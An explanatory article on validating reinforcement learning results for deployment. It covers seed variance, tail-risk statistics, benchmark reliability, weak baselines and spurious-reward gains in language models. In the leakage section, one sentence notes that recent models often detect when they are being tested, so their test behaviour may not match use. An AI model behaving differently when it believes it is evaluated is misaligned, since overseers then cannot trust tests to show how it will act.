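# Validating reinforcement learning results before high-stakes deployment

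## What a reinforcement learning result claims and what deployment needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program receives a numerical score for the outcome of what it tries, without being shown the correct action, and over many attempts shifts towards whatever scored well. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the opening chapter of *Reinforcement Learning*, name delayed reward as the other distinguishing feature besides trial and error, since an action can change the next situation and, through it, every later score. The approach became widely known when programs trained this way played arcade games at superhuman level. Engineers have since used it to steer stratospheric balloons and to match drivers with riders at Lyft. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning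 Research*, observes that most, if not all, of the real-world successes needed a team of specialists.

A published success in reinforcement learning usually supports a narrower claim than a hospital or an air force needs before deploying the program. This gap appears even in a very small case.

### A small example

In the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, a free two-dimensional game that researchers use for practice, a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The agent is the program that controls the craft. The environment is everything the agent acts on (the craft, the ground, gravity), and here it is a simulator, meaning software that imitates a physical system. At each step the agent receives eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one each for tilt and rotation, and one for each leg to show whether it touches the ground. It then picks one of four actions: do nothing, or fire the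 left, main or right engine.

The environment gives a reward after every step. The reward rises as the craft nears the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, and each frame of main-engine firing subtracts 0.3. A safe landing adds 100 points, and a crash subtracts 100. An episode is one attempt, which starts with the craft at the top of the screen and ends when it comes to rest or crashes. The total reward over an episode is the return, and a return of 200 or more counts as a solution.

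An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and is usually a neural network. Training starts with a policy that acts more or less at random. Over many episodes, a training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that lead to high returns more likely. One pass through this process is called a training run. At the end of a run, the engineers can freeze the policy, which means they stop changing it.

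A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run. In *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, the seed controls the network's initial weights, the sampling of actions, the starting state of each episode and the order in which the algorithm revisits past experience. The same code with a different seed gives an independent run and a different policy.

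### Claims about a method and claims about a policy

An algorithm claim, such as "this method learns to land better than the older one," is about how well a training method does on average over many training runs. A policy claim, such as "this network will land our craft," is about how one frozen policy will behave in use.

Research papers mostly make claims about algorithms. *Let's Play Again* (2019) describes the usual practice as training a few models and reporting an aggregate of their scores. That suits a scientist who wants to know which method to build on. But a deployer gets one network, and networks trained with the same method can differ a good deal. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares them to animals of one species, some of which learn a maze much faster than others. Testing can also miss these differences. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization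 in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), retraining with another seed could change how the agent behaved outside the test conditions without changing its test score.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures variation across training runs separately from variation across repeated episodes of one fixed policy. Among the common algorithms it ranks, those with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

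Even for a single policy, an average return can hide serious failures. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) describes a hypothetical robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs on the other mornings. Its average return is the same as that of a robot that cooks a decent breakfast every day. The lander's average can hide failures in the same way. Suppose a frozen policy scores 260 in 95 episodes out of 100 and crashes in the other five, scoring −100 each time. Its average is 0.95 × 260 − 0.05 × 100 = 242, well above the 200-point mark, even though it crashes in 5% of episodes.

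Which statistic would expose this? Flageat and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for spread from the average, and they measure spread by the median distance from the median return. That measure resists outliers by design. For the lander it is zero, because more than half the episodes score exactly 260, so the crashes drop out of sight. Chan and colleagues use a measure from finance, conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst outcomes only:

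CVaR<sub>α</sub>(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR<sub>α</sub>(X)]

Here X is the return and VaR<sub>α</sub> is the cutoff for the worst fraction α of episodes. With α at 5%, the lander's figure is −100, which is the more useful number for a deployment decision.

A researcher who trains twenty policies and reports only the best misleads readers about the algorithm, but a deployer may train twenty and keep the best, provided they then confirm its score on fresh episodes that played no part in the choice. The claim about that policy no longer applies once anyone retrains the network. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, lists changes in the environment that force redesign and redeployment among the field's central challenges, so a deployer may have to repeat the confirmation many times.

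### Reproducibility, verification and validation

Reproducibility and replicability are often used interchangeably, but they mean different things. The National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results from separate studies of the same question. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) draws a similar distinction.

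The other two words, verification and validation, come from engineering. In NASA's systems engineering guidance, verification shows that a product complies with its written requirements, and validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. *Validation vs. Verification*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, phrases verification as "Did we build the system correctly?" and validation as "Did we build the right system?" *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, adopts an international standard's definition of validation, which calls for objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use.

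Suppose a company wants to fly the lander policy on a real craft. If a second laboratory runs the published code with the published seeds and gets the same average of 242, the result is reproducible. If the contract requires 95 safe landings in 100 simulated episodes without wind, and the policy achieves them, the company has verified the policy. Neither finding shows that the craft will land its cargo intact. The simulator has unlimited fuel, no wind by default, and a documented bug that shifts the side thrusters as the craft tilts. A policy that hovers for a long time before descending could pass both checks and still run out of fuel on its first real flight. Only validation would reveal that the contract omitted fuel use.

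NASA accepts simulated conditions for validation, so a simulator can be useful for this purpose. But someone has to show that it resembles the intended environment in the respects that matter.

In research papers, "verification" often has the narrower meaning of formal verification, a mathematical proof that a trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of proving that, when a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, no sensor reading within the noise limits makes its policy choose "forward". Such a proof is stronger than any number of trials, but it covers only one requirement in a specification and cannot reveal that another is missing.

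### Why this is harder than validating an image classifier

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures, and its developers test it on labelled pictures they held back. Its answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next. If the held-back pictures are representative of those in use, a 1% error rate in the test predicts about 1% in use.

No such fixed test set exists for a policy, because its own actions determine which situations it encounters. A lander that brakes late will have fast, low approaches that a cautious lander never encounters. Records of human pilots' flights would contain few of these approaches.

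Errors can also compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert. If the program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, each step carries a chance of about ε of a first mistake. That mistake may take the program somewhere the expert never went, where it has learned nothing and may get every remaining step wrong. Over a task of T steps, the expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T²ε, compared with Tε for a classifier with the same error rate. With one error in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, that is up to 10 expected mistakes instead of 0.1.

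Quadratic growth is a worst case. Ross and colleagues show that mistakes grow only in proportion to T if the program trains on the situations its own actions produce and can recover from a mistake within a few steps. Reinforcement learning usually does train on such situations, which gives it some of this protection, but only in situations that arise in training. Errors can also grow even faster than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

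Formal proof does not easily fill the gap. According to Marzari and colleagues, the most mature tools check one decision at a time and do not model the environment. A policy can pass the check at every step and still lead to a collision. Other tools check whole sequences of actions, but the computation they need rises steeply with the length of the sequence and the complexity of the system.

The last difficulty is that the reward may not express the aim. A reward is a designer's attempt to score outcomes, not a known right answer like the label on a photograph, and training optimizes for that score. In *Lunar Lander*, the difference between a safe landing and a crash is 200 points, which equals the penalty for firing the main engine for about 667 frames. The owner of a real spacecraft probably would not accept that trade-off. Changes that make learning easier can also distort the reward.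 Castro notes that researchers who train agents on Atari games commonly clip every reward to between −1 and 1, which leaves the agent unable to tell a gain of 1 point from a gain of 1,000. A high return shows that the agent does well by the chosen reward, but somebody still has to check that the reward reflects the aim.

### From a paper to a deployment

Anyone who decides to deploy a system based on a paper's headline score makes six inferences, often without stating them. Any one of these inferences can be sound even if the next is not.

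1. The score is not chance. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs of one training objective, identical except for the seed, put the measured effect at +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a single run could have supported either conclusion. Enough runs settle this, but an advantage that holds over a hundred seeds may still come from careful tuning of the new method and careless tuning of the old one.

2. The comparison was fair. A baseline is the existing method or untrained model against which a new result is compared, and a weak one flatters the newcomer. Castro recounts how one team reported beating an established Atari method called Rainbow, until others tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger. Software defaults matter as well: two popular libraries end an episode when the player loses a life and two others do not, which can change scores considerably. Even a scrupulous comparison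 ranks the methods only on the task that the researchers chose, which may not be the user's task.

3. The test measures the real task. Castro shows that the ranking of two well-known algorithms can change dramatically with the subset of Atari games in the test. For language models trained by reinforcement learning, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that the gap between training and test performance nearly vanishes on current benchmarks, and takes this as a sign that they may no longer measure how well a method generalises. A test can pose exactly the right task and still pose it in a simulator with the wrong physics.

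4. The result survives the move out of the simulator. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between an agent's performance in the simulator and in the real setting. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the possible changes into starting states, the way the environment responds to actions, rewards, and what the agent observes. Many of these are numbers that somebody typed in. In Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a game about crossing slippery ice, the player moves in the chosen direction one time in three because the default setting is one third. Much work never reaches this stage: *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) describes a smart-home heating controller that saved energy in its makers' own simulator and that nobody tried in a house. A policy that copes with real weather may still lose to an adversary, because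 weather does not search for its weak points.

5. The result survives an opponent. In war, in network security and in games, someone may train an adversarial policy, which is an opponent built to find and exploit the weaknesses of one particular agent. Average performance against ordinary opponents gives little idea of how such a contest will end. Resistance to every known attack, in turn, leaves open how often the system fails with nobody attacking it.

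6. Rare failures are rare enough. What counts as enough depends on the use, and ordinary testing reaches its limit early, since a hundred clean landings cannot rule out a crash rate of one in fifty.

A deployer who tests the frozen policy directly does not need to know whether the training method beat its rivals fairly, because a lander that works is useful however the rivals performed. But a fair comparison does not replace testing the policy. Reporting more seeds cannot show how the policy would be affected by fuel, wind or an enemy that the simulator left out.

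## Atari games and simulated robots: how much of a benchmark score is chance

Researchers in reinforcement learning mostly compare training algorithms on video games and simulated robots. Each training run takes a lot of computation, so they tend to do few. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trace this habit to DQN, the program that made Atari games a standard test. Since then, five runs or fewer per task have been common. Even five runs on each of some 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor. With so few runs, an algorithm can appear better than another just because its random seeds were lucky.

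### One algorithm, two results

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, measured how much random seeds, code and settings could change a score. They trained four popular algorithms (TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR) to move simulated robots such as HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and the one-legged Hopper. They used the same five seeds throughout and changed one thing at a time, leaving the other settings at their defaults.

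The choice of code alone could decide which algorithm scored higher. On HalfCheetah, with the same settings, DDPG averaged 4,198 in OpenAI's code and 1,573 in a library called rllab. TRPO's original code averaged 1,939, which is worse than the first version of DDPG but better than the second. A larger network lowered PPO's score on the same robot from 2,201 to −1,180. The ranking could also depend on the robot. In a separate comparison, DDPG beat TRPO on HalfCheetah by 5,037 to 1,255 but lost on Hopper by 1,632 to 2,965, so a paper that reported only HalfCheetah would have shown DDPG clearly ahead.

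Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were clearly separated, and a standard significance test gave p = 0.0016. Most readers would accept that result as proof of a real difference between two algorithms, but both groups used the same algorithm. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this single split shows that seeds can produce such a gap, but not how often they do.

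### Atari with a hundred runs per game

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much of a score is chance on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that limits an algorithm to two to three hours of play per game. Most published results on it came from three or five runs. The team trained five published algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on every game. Each run's score was its average return over 100 episodes after training, scaled so that random play is 0 and an average human is 1. They then repeatedly drew small groups from the 100 runs to see what a laboratory with only a few runs might have reported.

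Papers on this benchmark usually reported a point estimate, a single number with no range around it. This was usually the median across games of an algorithm's average score on each game. These medians varied so much between small groups of runs that several published figures were far too high or too low. They were also biased. With five runs, SPR's expected median differed from its median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of its advantage over DrQ. Agarwal and colleagues found that even with 100 runs on each side, comparing SPR with itself could show a difference of 20%.

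Some published rankings turned out to be unreliable. OTR's reported score was higher than DER's, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be the better algorithm. CURL had also appeared to beat DER, mainly because of how it was scored. Its reported score was the highest of ten tests during training, whereas the usual practice is to report performance at the end. The highest of ten noisy measurements tends to be high even if performance has not improved. When scored the same way, DER did far better than CURL's published result. The reported scores for a sixth algorithm, SUNRISE, used the best of eight settings for each game, and much of its lead over DER came from that choice.

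The problem also appeared on a set of simulated robot tasks from DeepMind, where most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they were reported to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, one algorithm reported as an improvement over another had only a 40–50% chance of beating it on a randomly chosen game.

### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap interval

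Few laboratories can afford 100 runs per game, so Agarwal and colleagues proposed better statistics for small samples. One is the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of all scores. Suppose an algorithm has two runs on each of four games:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| D | 5.0 | 9.0 |

The ordinary mean is 2.14, more than twice the human level, although the algorithm exceeds that level on only one game. The interquartile mean drops the lowest two and the highest two of the eight scores and averages the rest, which gives (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.7. The median over games is also 0.7 here. On a benchmark of 26 games, however, the interquartile mean varies less from sample to sample, because it uses half of all the runs while the median depends on the two middle games.

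The second statistic is a range around that number, the stratified bootstrap interval. It imitates repeating the experiment by drawing again from the scores already in hand:

1. For each game, draw two scores at random from that game's own two, allowing repeats. Game B might give 0.4 and 0.4, or 0.4 and 0.8. Drawing within each game is what makes the method "stratified", and it keeps every game equally represented.
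2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the eight drawn scores.
3. Repeat this many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions.
4. Put the results in order and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

This example is small enough to work out exactly. The interquartile mean is 0.5 in 1 draw out of 16, 0.6 in 4, 0.7 in 6, 0.8 in 4 and 0.9 in 1. Each end value occurs more than 2.5% of the time, so the interval runs from 0.5 to 0.9. A rival algorithm with a score of 0.8 would have no clear lead.

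Two runs per game are too few for a trustworthy confidence interval, because resampling those runs can never produce a score worse than the worst one observed. In tests on Atari 100k, the intervals were too narrow with three runs per game and about right with ten. An interval for a single game needed 20 to 30 runs or more.

The interquartile mean is better for comparing algorithms than for making a safety decision. In the example, the interquartile mean would still be 0.7 if the algorithm scored zero on both runs of game A. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend publishing a performance profile, a curve that shows the share of runs above each possible score. A deployer would learn more from the low end of that curve than from the interquartile mean.

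### Which kinds of variation concern a deployer

Chan and colleagues built their reliability metrics from two measures, spread and risk. They measure spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and risk with conditional value at risk, the worst-case average that exposed the lander's crashes. They apply both measures to three sources of variation, each of which matters to a different user.

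| What varies | Spread | Risk | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance over time within one training run | Size of the short-term fluctuations | Worst sudden drops, and worst falls from an earlier peak | Operators whose system keeps learning in use |
| Separate training runs | Range of scores across runs | Average of the worst runs | Anyone who will train or retrain the system |
| Episodes of one frozen policy | Range of returns across episodes | Average of the worst episodes | Every deployer |

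An algorithm can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Chan and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 30 times per simulated robot, then ran each frozen policy for 30 episodes. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance. SAC was more reliable than TD3 during training, but both did relatively poorly on spread and risk once the policies were frozen, so a buyer who chose by median score would have picked algorithms whose finished policies were among the least consistent.

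The most useful entry in the table for a deployment decision is the frozen policy's risk across episodes, but the published version needs two changes. Chan and colleagues convert their metrics to rankings to combine different tasks. The deployer of a single system needs the actual figure, since the safest of five algorithms may still be unsafe. The deployer also needs many more episodes. If "worst" means the worst 5%, then 30 episodes include only one or two such cases.

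Consistency also depends on the kind of disturbance. Flageat and colleagues ran each policy for 256 episodes with different kinds of noise. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the typical deviation of SAC's returns was 1.7 points when only the starting position varied and 119 when noise also disturbed the robot's actions. The tests used the same noise as training, so the figures do not cover disturbances new to the policy.

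### Whether rigorous rankings are affordable

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that better statistics will not fix benchmark rankings, because a trustworthy ranking takes too much computation. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of fourteen small, classic tasks, which gave them a near-exact measure of each algorithm's true performance. They then sampled from these runs to simulate 1,000 experiments at each of several sizes, and checked how often the bootstrap confidence intervals contained the true value.

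Jordan and colleagues concluded that nobody should rely on such confidence intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and task. Even at 100 seeds, the intervals were about 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. When they weighted the tasks so that no algorithm could win through a favourable choice of weights, finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more. Many highly cited papers used one, three or five seeds, so even the 100-seed minimum would require at least 20 times more computing.

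Jordan and colleagues set a minimum of 100 seeds, far more than the ten that Agarwal and colleagues found sufficient, partly because they used a harder test. Agarwal and colleagues checked the interval for one algorithm at a time, using a statistic that ignores extreme scores. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once, and they used the ordinary mean so that bad failures would count. They accept that fewer seeds are enough when one algorithm is far ahead of the rest, so the argument about the amount of computation needed is strongest against claims of small improvements.

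One proposed remedy is scientific testing, which uses controlled experiments to study how an algorithm works rather than comparing algorithms to see which performs best. In one such experiment, an agent explored a grid of four rooms with a small prize nearby and a larger one further off. The experiment tested whether exploration methods improve the policy everywhere or only in the places the agent visits often. Methods that restarted the agent in rarely visited places improved the policy over more of the grid, though none came close to the best possible policy. Such findings matter for deployment because an accident may begin in a state the agent seldom saw in training. In a survey of 144 experimental papers from a leading 2022 conference, 91% contained benchmark comparisons and 35% contained scientific tests.

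Castro, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the interquartile mean to the field, agrees about the aim but defends the benchmarks. Castro argues that Atari games remain useful because researchers know them well and because professional designers made them for people to play, which leaves researchers less room to build tasks that favour their own methods. Castro recommends analysing results game by game, tuning an algorithm on one set of games and judging it on another, and stating every setting that defines the task. Two settings that look trivial had a large effect on DQN's scores: the number of screen frames an agent sees at once and the number of frames for which it holds each action.

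This kind of understanding would help an engineer predict where a method will fail, but a buyer choosing between two controllers would still have to rank them. That comparison is narrower than a benchmark because it involves only two frozen policies and one task, and the buyer can spend the whole testing budget on episodes.

### Seeds, maps and evaluation noise in 2026

Researchers have adopted the improved statistics more readily than the larger samples. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, uses five seeds with the interquartile mean and stratified bootstrap intervals, and calls this the "community accepted way". In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval, averaged over tasks, extended about 90% either side of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and still 22% with five. With three seeds, the order of the methods was unclear for most of training.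 Larger samples do appear where tasks are small. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), for example, trains every variant on the same 50 seeds. Small gains take the most seeds to confirm. For language models, *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that confirming a gain of two percentage points takes about 99 seeds per method.

A run's score also depends on the test levels and on luck during the test, so more seeds are not always the right remedy. Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured these influences separately in *Memory or a Clock?*. The task was to find a red ball on a small grid within 32 steps while seeing only the area just ahead. Two agents, one with a memory in its network and one without, each trained on the same 30 seeds. Each frozen policy then played the same 64 test maps three more times with fresh random draws. The agent with memory succeeded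 in 84.0% of episodes and the other in 58.9%.

The variance V of the gap between the two agents, for a single seed, has three parts:

V = σ²<sub>seed</sub> + σ²<sub>seed×map</sub> / M + σ²<sub>noise</sub> / (M × R)

The first part is real variation between training runs. The second arises because some runs suit some maps better than others, and it shrinks as the number of maps M grows. The third is evaluation noise, since the same policy can succeed on a map once and fail the next time. It shrinks as M or the number of repeats R grows. To detect a true gap δ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 7.85 × V / δ² seeds, so halving the gap quadruples the number of seeds needed. On this task, a 20-point gap needed 3 seeds, a 10-point gap 11 and a 5-point gap 43.

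Evaluation noise made up only a quarter of the variance in the final gap, so repeating the tests only slightly reduced the number of seeds needed. Noise had a much larger effect on the yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task, which required it to pass a threshold at two checks in a row. For the agent with memory, 76% of the variance in this verdict was evaluation noise. Replaying the same saved policies reversed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs. A certification test with a pass mark could have the same problem if it had few episodes and candidates scored close to the mark.

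A claim about new maps is harder to support than a claim about the 64 maps in the test. Reveron-Fonseca needed 21 seeds to estimate the gap to within five points on those 64 maps, and 178 to do so for maps in general. Adding maps would have helped more than adding seeds.

The 25-point gap was statistically beyond doubt, but most of the apparent benefit of memory came from being able to count steps. The reward in this task falls with time, so Reveron-Fonseca gave a memoryless network of the same size the current step number. That network succeeded in 91.7% of episodes on a fresh set of maps, against 95.0% for the network with memory. Extra seeds would only have measured the gap more precisely. Explaining it took a controlled experiment of the kind Jordan and colleagues recommend, and the whole study ran on one laptop.

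### Why an exact rerun is weak evidence

Runs used to be hard to reproduce exactly, even with a fixed seed. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores. The scores differed because graphics processors do not always carry out calculations in the same order. Careful engineering can now remove this variation. Reveron-Fonseca repeated six runs and got bit-for-bit identical networks.

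In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained a simulated drone to hover, five times with one seed and five times with different seeds. The five runs with the same seed all scored 18.43, and every saved network matched its counterparts in the other runs exactly. The runs with different seeds averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, and no saved networks matched. An auditor who saw only the same-seed runs would estimate the variation between runs as zero.

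Rerunning fully deterministic software gives the same result whether the algorithm is reliable or erratic, so matching results are not evidence of reliability. Five identical runs provide no more information about the algorithm than one. They also provide no more information about the frozen policy if every test uses the same fixed set of episodes, as in this experiment.

An exact rerun confirms that a result is reproducible, which guards against error and fraud, and it lets investigators recreate the network behind a failure. Evidence of reliability, however, has to come from new random draws, which means new seeds for a claim about the algorithm and new episodes for a claim about the policy. When new episodes would mean experimenting on patients, evaluators use off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's performance from records of other people's decisions.

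## Language models trained by reinforcement learning: weak baselines and gains from random rewards

Researchers can easily test a language model on new questions, since this costs little and puts no patient at risk. They have had more trouble measuring how good the model was before reinforcement learning.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, each token is an action and a complete answer is an episode. Developers first pretrain the model by training it to predict huge amounts of text. Many then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer and gives 1 point if it is right and 0 if not. Mathematics suits this method because a program can compare an answer with the known solution. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) credits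 the method with bringing models to human level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

A popular algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one problem, for example four.
2. The checker scores them. Suppose only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean (0.25) from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (0.43). The right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.
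4. The algorithm adjusts the network to make the tokens of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. A rule called clipping limits how far any token's probability can move in one round, for example to 20% of its old value.

If a coin flip replaced the checker, right and wrong answers would be equally likely to be rewarded. The adjustments should then cancel out over time, and the model should learn nothing.

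### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, compared different rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, assigning rewards by coin flip added 21.4, and rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong solution added 24.1.

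Other model families did not respond this way. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, made significant gains only with correct rewards, and Meta's Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random or incorrect rewards. Many papers had tested new training methods mainly or only on Qwen models. A team that tested a new reward only on Qwen could therefore credit it with a gain that random rewards would also have produced. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one of which trains on a single example, and found that both worked on Qwen models but often failed on others.

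Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score partly because they made it write code more often. Before this training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, against 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. To check that writing code caused the gain, Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any further training. The same sentence cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

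### How good was the untrained model?

If one sentence can add 15 points, the starting score of 49.4% is a doubtful measure of what the model could already do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including this one. They compared each paper's baseline score for the untrained model with figures from Alibaba or from a standardised retest in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the papers' baselines were far too low, and several trained models scored below the untrained model when it was measured properly. Possible causes of the low baselines included badly formatted prompts, software that failed to find the answer in the model's output, and unsuitable settings for how randomly the model picks its words.

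Hochlehnert and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500, about 15 points above the baseline in *Spurious Rewards*. The table compares the reported results with both baselines.

| Reward used in training | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Difference from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Model's own most common answer | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 |
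| Known wrong answer | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Coin flip | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any answer in the required format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column compares scores from two different test set-ups, so it is not a corrected gain. A better set-up might also raise the trained model's score, and if it added the same 15 points, the original gains would be unchanged. When a reader raised this objection, Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should test all the models in one set-up, but said that to their knowledge the papers' trained models had not been released. They maintained the narrower point that an improvement is poor evidence of better reasoning if different test settings can produce the same improvement.

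The original team's follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, supports that point. It describes a meaningless prompt that raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over the standard prompt, almost as much as training with coin-flip rewards did. Shao and colleagues maintain that their training results hold across different prompts.

Hochlehnert and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for released models by testing each one before and after reinforcement learning in the same set-up. Their tests included the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year.

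| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |

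The gains of 10–15% reported for the Open-RS models on AIME and two other tests disappeared. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, kept its gains. Open Reasoner Zero improved greatly on every test and also beat the version of Qwen2.5-7B that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. Oat-Zero-7B improved a great deal on MATH-500, but a buyer could have got a higher score, 82.9%, without any further training by using Alibaba's tuned version of the same starting model.

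A single AIME result is very noisy, since one question is worth 3.3 points and a model can answer the same question differently each time. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated tests with new sampling seeds, the standard deviation was between 5 and 15 points. Running the same model on different hardware could change its score by up to 8 points. They therefore averaged ten repetitions for AIME. Those repetitions support a policy claim about each released model, but not an algorithm claim about the method used to train it.

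Which of two models performs better can depend on the test settings, so comparing them in one set-up does not always settle the question. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a trained model that beat its baseline by 16.7 points when both always chose the most likely next token, but lost by 23.6 points when both could write out long reasoning first. A deployer should therefore test with the settings the system will use in deployment.

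### Leaked test questions

Oat-Zero-7B gained seven points on AIME 2024 and almost nothing on AIME 2025. One possible reason is leakage, meaning that test questions were in the training data. Developers pretrain models on web pages collected in bulk, which often include well-known questions and their solutions. A model may then recall an answer that it appears to work out. Another possible reason is that developers chose the methods and settings that did best on the older test.

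*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the random-reward gains on Qwen2.5 models to test questions leaking into their training data. To rule out recall, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen in training. Correct rewards steadily improved the models on these problems, but random and wrong rewards did not. Results in *Spurious Rewards* also suggest leakage. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

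*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies network layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. For these tests, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This rule probably overstates leakage, because it also counts questions the model now gets right because it writes code more often or formats its answers better.

Exact recall cannot be the whole explanation either. Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar questions, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered accurately. But when they retold the questions with a different story, the model stopped writing code. This suggests that pretraining had made it familiar with common types of question as well as particular questions.

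New questions protect against leakage, but recent models often detect when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

### Random rewards as a probe

Researchers still disagree about how random rewards can improve a model. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change in one round of training. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60, while a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random updates may therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies, which helps if those tendencies are good. When the team removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, and performance in some runs rose or fell by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem. Given two equally good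 options, GRPO drifted towards the one the model was already more likely to choose, while an older algorithm, REINFORCE, did not.

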